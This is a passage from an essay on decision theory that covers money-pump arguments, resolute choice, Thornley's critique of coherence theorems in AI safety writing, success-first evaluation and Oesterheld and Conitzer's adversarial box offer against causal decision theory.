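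The salesman can exploit her by changing his offers, as the dean did. He first offers to leave for a penny. If she declines, he will offer to swap her A for C, and if she declines that too, he will offer to swap it for B. She knows she would accept B at the end, so declining C would get her B. She prefers C to B, so she would take C. Declining to pay at the start would therefore get her C, and she prefers A less a penny to C, so she pays him to leave. The myopic chooser does better this time. She refuses to pay, refuses C because she prefers A, and accepts B.

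A resolute chooser adopts a plan at the start and carries it out, even where she would have chosen differently without the plan. No plan is best by her preferences, since for each ticket there is another she prefers. But she has a good reason not to plan on A less a penny, because A beats it and also beats everything it beats. So she settles on one of the other results and doesn't lose the penny.

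| | B, then C, then A back for a penny | Leave for a penny, then C, then B |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | A less a penny | B |
| Sophisticated | B | A less a penny |
| Resolute | A, B or C | A, B or C |

Gustafsson argues that the backward reasoning in the right-hand column doesn't need to assume that the buyer will choose rationally after making the mistake of not paying the salesman. If she could decline both the penny deal and C without being irrational, she would still be rational at the last offer and would take B. But she prefers C to B, so declining C would have been irrational. A buyer who is still rational at the middle offer therefore takes C. She prefers A less a penny to C, so declining the penny deal was irrational too.

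### Sticking to a plan

Only the resolute buyer is safe from both sets of offers. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a LessWrong post, objects that money pumps work only on people who ignore the past. Gustafsson calls this assumption decision-tree separability. Under it, whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. A buyer who rejects it can refuse any trade that would complete a pump. She could even refuse every trade, though she would then miss the good ones.

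*Money-Pump Arguments* considers six accounts of resolute choice and rejects them all. On the simplest account, the buyer acts against her own preference. Suppose she planned to keep A, has turned down the first two offers, and can now have B, which she prefers, all things considered. Her plan was better than paying the salesman to leave, but he is no longer asking her to pay for that, so Gustafsson sees no reason for her to keep A.

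She might instead change her preferences when she adopts the plan, so that she likes A best. This saves her penny, but if she has to give up her circular preferences to be safe, the argument against them has succeeded. Or the plan might make her unable to accept B. Gustafsson replies that a power to bind herself would be an option that the original problem doesn't include.

On another account, she cares about keeping to her plans, and on yet another, about not being someone's money pump. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about either for its own sake, because by the last offer the reasons for the plan are gone and any lost chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost. This is the least convincing of the replies, since many people value keeping their resolutions, and Gustafsson admits that ruling this out goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. But without some limit on what people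 may care about, any series of trades could count as rational.

The same dispute arises over blackmail, because policy selection is a kind of resoluteness. A policy selector who finds the researcher's virus loses $150 million when it could lose $100 million, because it follows a plan it judged best from an earlier point. Separability forbids this, much as MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs does. So anyone who drops separability to refuse blackmail can't also use Gustafsson's argument to show that rational agents maximise expected utility. They would need another argument for the independence axiom.

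A defender of refusing could say that the two plans differ because the researcher responds to the agent's plan, while the salesman makes the same offers whatever the buyer has planned. This difference explains why the plan to refuse was worth having. But once the virus is out, that reason is in the past, just as the buyer's reason is.

### What the coherence theorems say

A resolute agent, on the remaining and more modest account, follows her plan unless she prefers not to. This kind of resoluteness can't help the buyer above, but it may help someone who has no preference between some of her options.

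In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) uses a similar idea against a common argument in AI safety writing. The argument is that theorems show an agent must act like an expected utility maximiser or risk following a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no such way. Since capable AI systems will avoid dominated strategies, the argument goes, they will maximise expected utility.

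Thornley checked the theorems that people cite and found none that says this:

- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says that preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. It doesn't mention losses, and neither do the similar theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey.
- Dutch book arguments are about losses, but they restrict an agent's probabilities and not its preferences.
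- The complete class theorem mentions dominated policies, but it assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

Gustafsson's arguments do connect the axioms to losses, but they rely on premises that one can deny, so they aren't theorems either.

Thornley questions the completeness axiom. A woman might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. If she were indifferent between the egg and the album, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. She might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and later swap the album for the egg alone. She would then have lost a dollar, though her preferences didn't require her to make either swap.

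She can rule out such losses by adopting a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. She remembers giving up the egg with the dollar, so she keeps the album rather than swapping it for the egg alone. Thornley proves that this policy never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she can reason backwards. Gustafsson would object that if she doesn't prefer the album to the egg, swapping it for the egg isn't irrational. That may be right, but Thornley is predicting what capable agents will do, and they have good reason to adopt a policy that protects them from these losses and never requires them to act against a preference.

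The policy could help some of Omega's customers. Suppose a buyer prefers A to C, but has no preference between A and B or between B and C. If she swaps A for B, the policy stops her from then swapping B for C. It doesn't help a buyer who prefers each new option to the last, because it would make her refuse C even though she prefers it to B. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. But the argument against circular preferences doesn't, so it still applies to this second buyer.

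A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* thought that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Yudkowsky uses the term more loosely, for any result showing that an agent must have a certain kind of consistency if it avoids harming itself in a certain way. Thornley answered that, whichever kinds of consistency and harm one chooses, either no such theorem exists or it doesn't support the conclusion about AI. The commenter was right about how the term is used, but the looser definition doesn't make the argument about AI work.

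Others have tried to show that gaps in an agent's preferences will close. *Why Not Subagents?*, a sequel to a post by John Wentworth, treats an agent with gaps as a committee of utility maximisers. Nate Soares had argued that the members would make contracts with one another that completed the committee's preferences. Thornley replied in a comment that *Why Not Subagents?* considers only one decision rule, which lets any member veto a trade for something that member ranks below what the committee holds now. Such a committee might refuse to swap the egg for the album even if it could then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. An agent that looked ahead would accept the album, because it would end up with either the album or the egg and a dollar, and it likes neither less than the egg.

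*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* proves a result for a small, deterministic world in which the agent cares only about the final state. One commenter objected that almost any behaviour may count as maximising some utility function, and that worries about AI depend on a much narrower kind of maximising.

### Why the refusers are richer

Money-pump reasoning can't show that an agent is irrational to pay once the virus is out. Refusing would cost $150 million, so the agent isn't paying for something it could have kept for free. Defenders of refusing instead point out that refusers end up richer.

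Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, defends this way of judging. A decision theorist should test a rule as a pharmacist tests a drug, by changing one thing, holding other things fixed and seeing what happens. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what we change. If we change the act and hold the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. If we change the agent's decision theory before the prediction, agents whose theories recommend one box earn far more. On this view, one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what to vary.

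Greene takes Schelling's work on coordination as a model. Two people in separate rooms win a prize if they both say "heads" or both say "tails". Standard game theory gives them no reason to favour either, so it implies that they should choose at random, which would win half the time. Most people say "heads" and win much more often. Schelling concluded that the rule that works best is rational, whatever its justification.

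Greene makes the comparison fair by assuming that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and that nobody rewards or punishes them for the theory they follow. Under these assumptions, agents who refuse do well both against the researcher with the virus and in Evidential Blackmail.

It is harder to find a theory that gets these results in general. Greene discusses several:

- Edward McClennen's resolute chooser keeps to plans she has actually made. This doesn't help if she first hears about a prediction after someone has made it.
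- David Gauthier proposed that people act on plans that were worth adopting. He later said that carrying out a plan is rational only if it leaves one better off than never having adopted it. That covers many promises, but an agent that refuses after finding the virus is $50 million worse off than if it had never planned to refuse.
- Meacham's agent does what it would have bound itself to do at the very beginning, before it had any evidence. Suppose the predictor made her forecast at noon on 1 July 2017. On a causal version of the theory, binding oneself to take one box helps only before that moment, and an agent with no evidence has no idea how likely it is to be before or after it.

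Greene thinks FDT might solve the last problem because it doesn't depend on when the prediction happened. But his own causal test can't support a conclusion about the agent's decision theory if the predictor acted before the agent existed, since the theory had no effect on the predictor. Greene says the experiment then tests whatever produced the agent.

### Did everyone have the same chances?

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, argues that being richer often shows only that someone had better opportunities. Suppose an observer puts a million dollars in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. Blue-eyed people who take only that box will end up far richer than green-eyed people who take both, but they still forgo the $1,000 in the other box. Their wealth is no reason to think they were right to leave it. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem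 is similar. If the predictor uses a brain scan, people who take one box tend to have the feature that she rewards.

The comparison with eye colour is weaker when a researcher reads the agent's source code, because she is examining how the agent decides, and eye colour doesn't depend on that. A causalist can reply that what the researcher saw is already fixed by the time the agent chooses, just as eye colour is.

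We can apply the same test to the blackmail cases. Once the virus is out, a payer can't do better than lose $100 million, while a refuser who never faced the virus didn't have to lose anything. Their opportunities were unequal, so the causalist can dismiss the comparison. In Evidential Blackmail, though, scandals are equally common among payers and refusers, and the message itself does no harm. A payer with no scandal could have ignored the message and kept the $100 million she wasted. A causalist can therefore use the refusers' wealth against EDT without admitting that similar comparisons count against CDT.

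Wells constructs another case against EDT, in which a fair coin settles the opportunities. If it lands heads, a box contains a cheque for $6,000, and if it lands tails, a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has also set a light:

- If the box contains the cheque and she expected the agent to take it for free, she turned the light on.
- If it contains the bill and she expected the agent to pay, she turned the light off.
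- Otherwise, she tossed a coin to decide.

The agent can look at the light at no cost, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Assume the predictor is perfect. When an evidential agent sees that the light is on, she reasons that if she pays, the box must contain the cheque, so she gains $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is one chance in three that it contains the bill, and she gains $2,667 on average, so she pays. If the light is off, she loses $3,667 on average by paying and $4,000 for certain by taking the box for free, so she pays then too. She foresees that looking would lead her to waste $3,000, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking.

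| | Cheque | Bill | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal agent | +$6,000 | −$4,000 | +$1,000 |
| Evidential agent | +$4,000 | −$6,000 | −$1,000 |

The causal agent looks at the light, ignores it and takes the box for free. She ends up $2,000 richer however the coin lands. A policy selector would do the same, because taking the box for free is clearly the best plan before anyone looks at the light.

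### One decision or a whole life

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that whether payers or refusers do better depends on which agents we compare. If the researcher sometimes threatens a refuser by mistake, payers do better among the agents she threatens, but refusers do better overall. Schwarz accepts both comparisons, and agrees that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should care about the overall one.

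He doesn't think that this makes refusing rational. He prefers to judge theories by how well they do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Selfish causal agents generally win on that test, though he admits that he can't prove it is the better one. The test favours CDT almost by design, since both hold the agent's situation fixed.

Schwarz also argues that functional agents can do worse over a lifetime. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A causal agent with the same father would not have children and would live a better life.

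A defender of FDT could reply that if the father had also followed CDT, he would have had no children, and the son would not exist to enjoy the better life. But this reply only shifts the disagreement to whether never being born counts as doing badly. The reply also suggests that a lifetime is too short for the comparison Schwarz's opponents want to make, since the benefit comes from a decision the father made before the son's life began.

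### Environments that punish a rule

Anyone can make a decision theory look bad by fining the people who follow it. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that no theory can do best in every possible problem, because someone could always reward people for following a different one. Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in Schwarz's review, therefore claim only that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in "fair" problems. In these problems, the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the dilemma at hand.

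Greene makes a similar restriction and compares it to testing medicine. If someone poisons only the patients who take a flu drug, that doesn't show the drug is ineffective. The restriction is reasonable, because an agent fined for its theory can't avoid the fine by acting differently. Newcomb's problem and the blackmail cases both satisfy the restriction, because the predictor and the researcher respond only to what people would do.

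But this doesn't settle which theory is best. Schwarz asks what it means for an outcome to "depend" on behaviour. If dependence means that behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causalist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz can find a reading on which functional agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT.

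An agent can also do badly by following her decision theory when nobody is trying to exploit her. Meacham describes an example from Frank Arntzenius, in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An evidential agent bets on the Red Sox whatever she hears, since winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. Over ten games she can expect to lose $7. A causal agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to win $7. Wells argues for the same conclusion but thinks this argument is subtly unsound, so he built the case with the light.

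Even if outcomes depend only on behaviour, any fixed response can do badly in some situations. Suppose a second researcher takes $200 million from anyone who would refuse the first one. Refusers now do worse than payers over their lives. This counts against a simple rule of never giving in, but not against policy selection, because a policy selector who knows about both researchers will switch to paying. Prosecutors who make an example of defendants who refuse plea bargains are a more realistic case. Greene suspects that no decision theory gives the best results in all appropriate problems. If so, a theory's success always depends on which problems one expects to face.

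### Losing money without a threat

Oesterheld and Conitzer try to avoid these disputes with a case in which the agent can walk away and nobody threatens him or cares what theory he follows. This is the offer of two boxes for $1 each, in which the seller has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer wouldn't take. She is right 75% of the time, so the buyer loses 25 cents on average if he buys one.

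A causal buyer still pays, because he gives at least one of the boxes an even chance or better of containing money.

A causalist might say that appealing to the 25-cent loss begs the question, because the loss is calculated using the probability that a box contains money *given* that he takes it, and CDT rejects that way of judging acts. The version in which he pays 20 cents on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale avoids this objection, since he could have kept the money by declining every offer. He knows all the offers in advance, and the seller need not know more than he does. By Gustafsson's second premise, he is therefore irrational, as is the buyer who has circular preferences.

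He could protest that on Monday he can't control what he will do on Tuesday. Gustafsson considers the same excuse from an agent with circular preferences and answers that her preferences are what prevent her from keeping to the free plan. CDT likewise prevents him from keeping to the free plan.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several other replies. One is that nobody could predict a causalist well enough to exploit him. But the seller only needs to do slightly better than chance. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in each box instead of $3. He then values one of them at $1.01 or more and pays $1 for it, but the box he buys contains just under 99 cents on average. People are often this predictable. By October 2020, an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic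 program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

Tossing a coin would make him unpredictable, but an agent who follows CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing a box. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees a coin. Under CDT, he then shouldn't toss it, since tossing it would cause him to get an empty box.

Another reply is that CDT isn't meant for such cases, so doing badly in them doesn't count against it. This reply is awkward for causalists because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best.

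A causalist could also defend the Monday payment by saying that agents often judge the same choice differently at different times. In Newcomb's problem, before a predictor scans his brain, a causal agent would pay to commit himself to taking one box, but after the scan he would take both if he had not committed. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept the defence in that case, because the scan ends the agent's influence over what is in the box. But the seller had already made the prediction on Sunday, so the agent loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday.

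The remaining option is to change the theory. We could require the buyer to choose an act that still looks best once he knows he will choose it, but no act meets that requirement. If he knows he will take box 1, box 2 looks better, and vice versa. If he knows he will take neither, both look worth buying. We could instead have him follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday. That saves him the 20 cents, but he still buys a box if Tuesday's offer is the only one.

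It also makes his choices depend on trivial things. Suppose he decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If he follows the plan he would have committed to before his first decision, he takes one box. If he had no decision to make about the peppermint, his first decision would come after the scan, and he would take both boxes.

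A more promising change is to let him use several sets of probabilities at once. Box 1 is probably empty under one set, and box 2 is probably empty under another. If he judges each purchase by the set that makes it look worst, he buys neither box. He can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since that gains him $1,000 under every set. The drawback is that he may turn down two bets even though he is sure that at least one of them would win.

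Someone who dislikes all these repairs can instead take only one box in Newcomb's problem. Agents who follow evidential or functional decision theory decline the seller's offer, though the evidential agent still loses to Conitzer's bookmaker in the coloured rooms.
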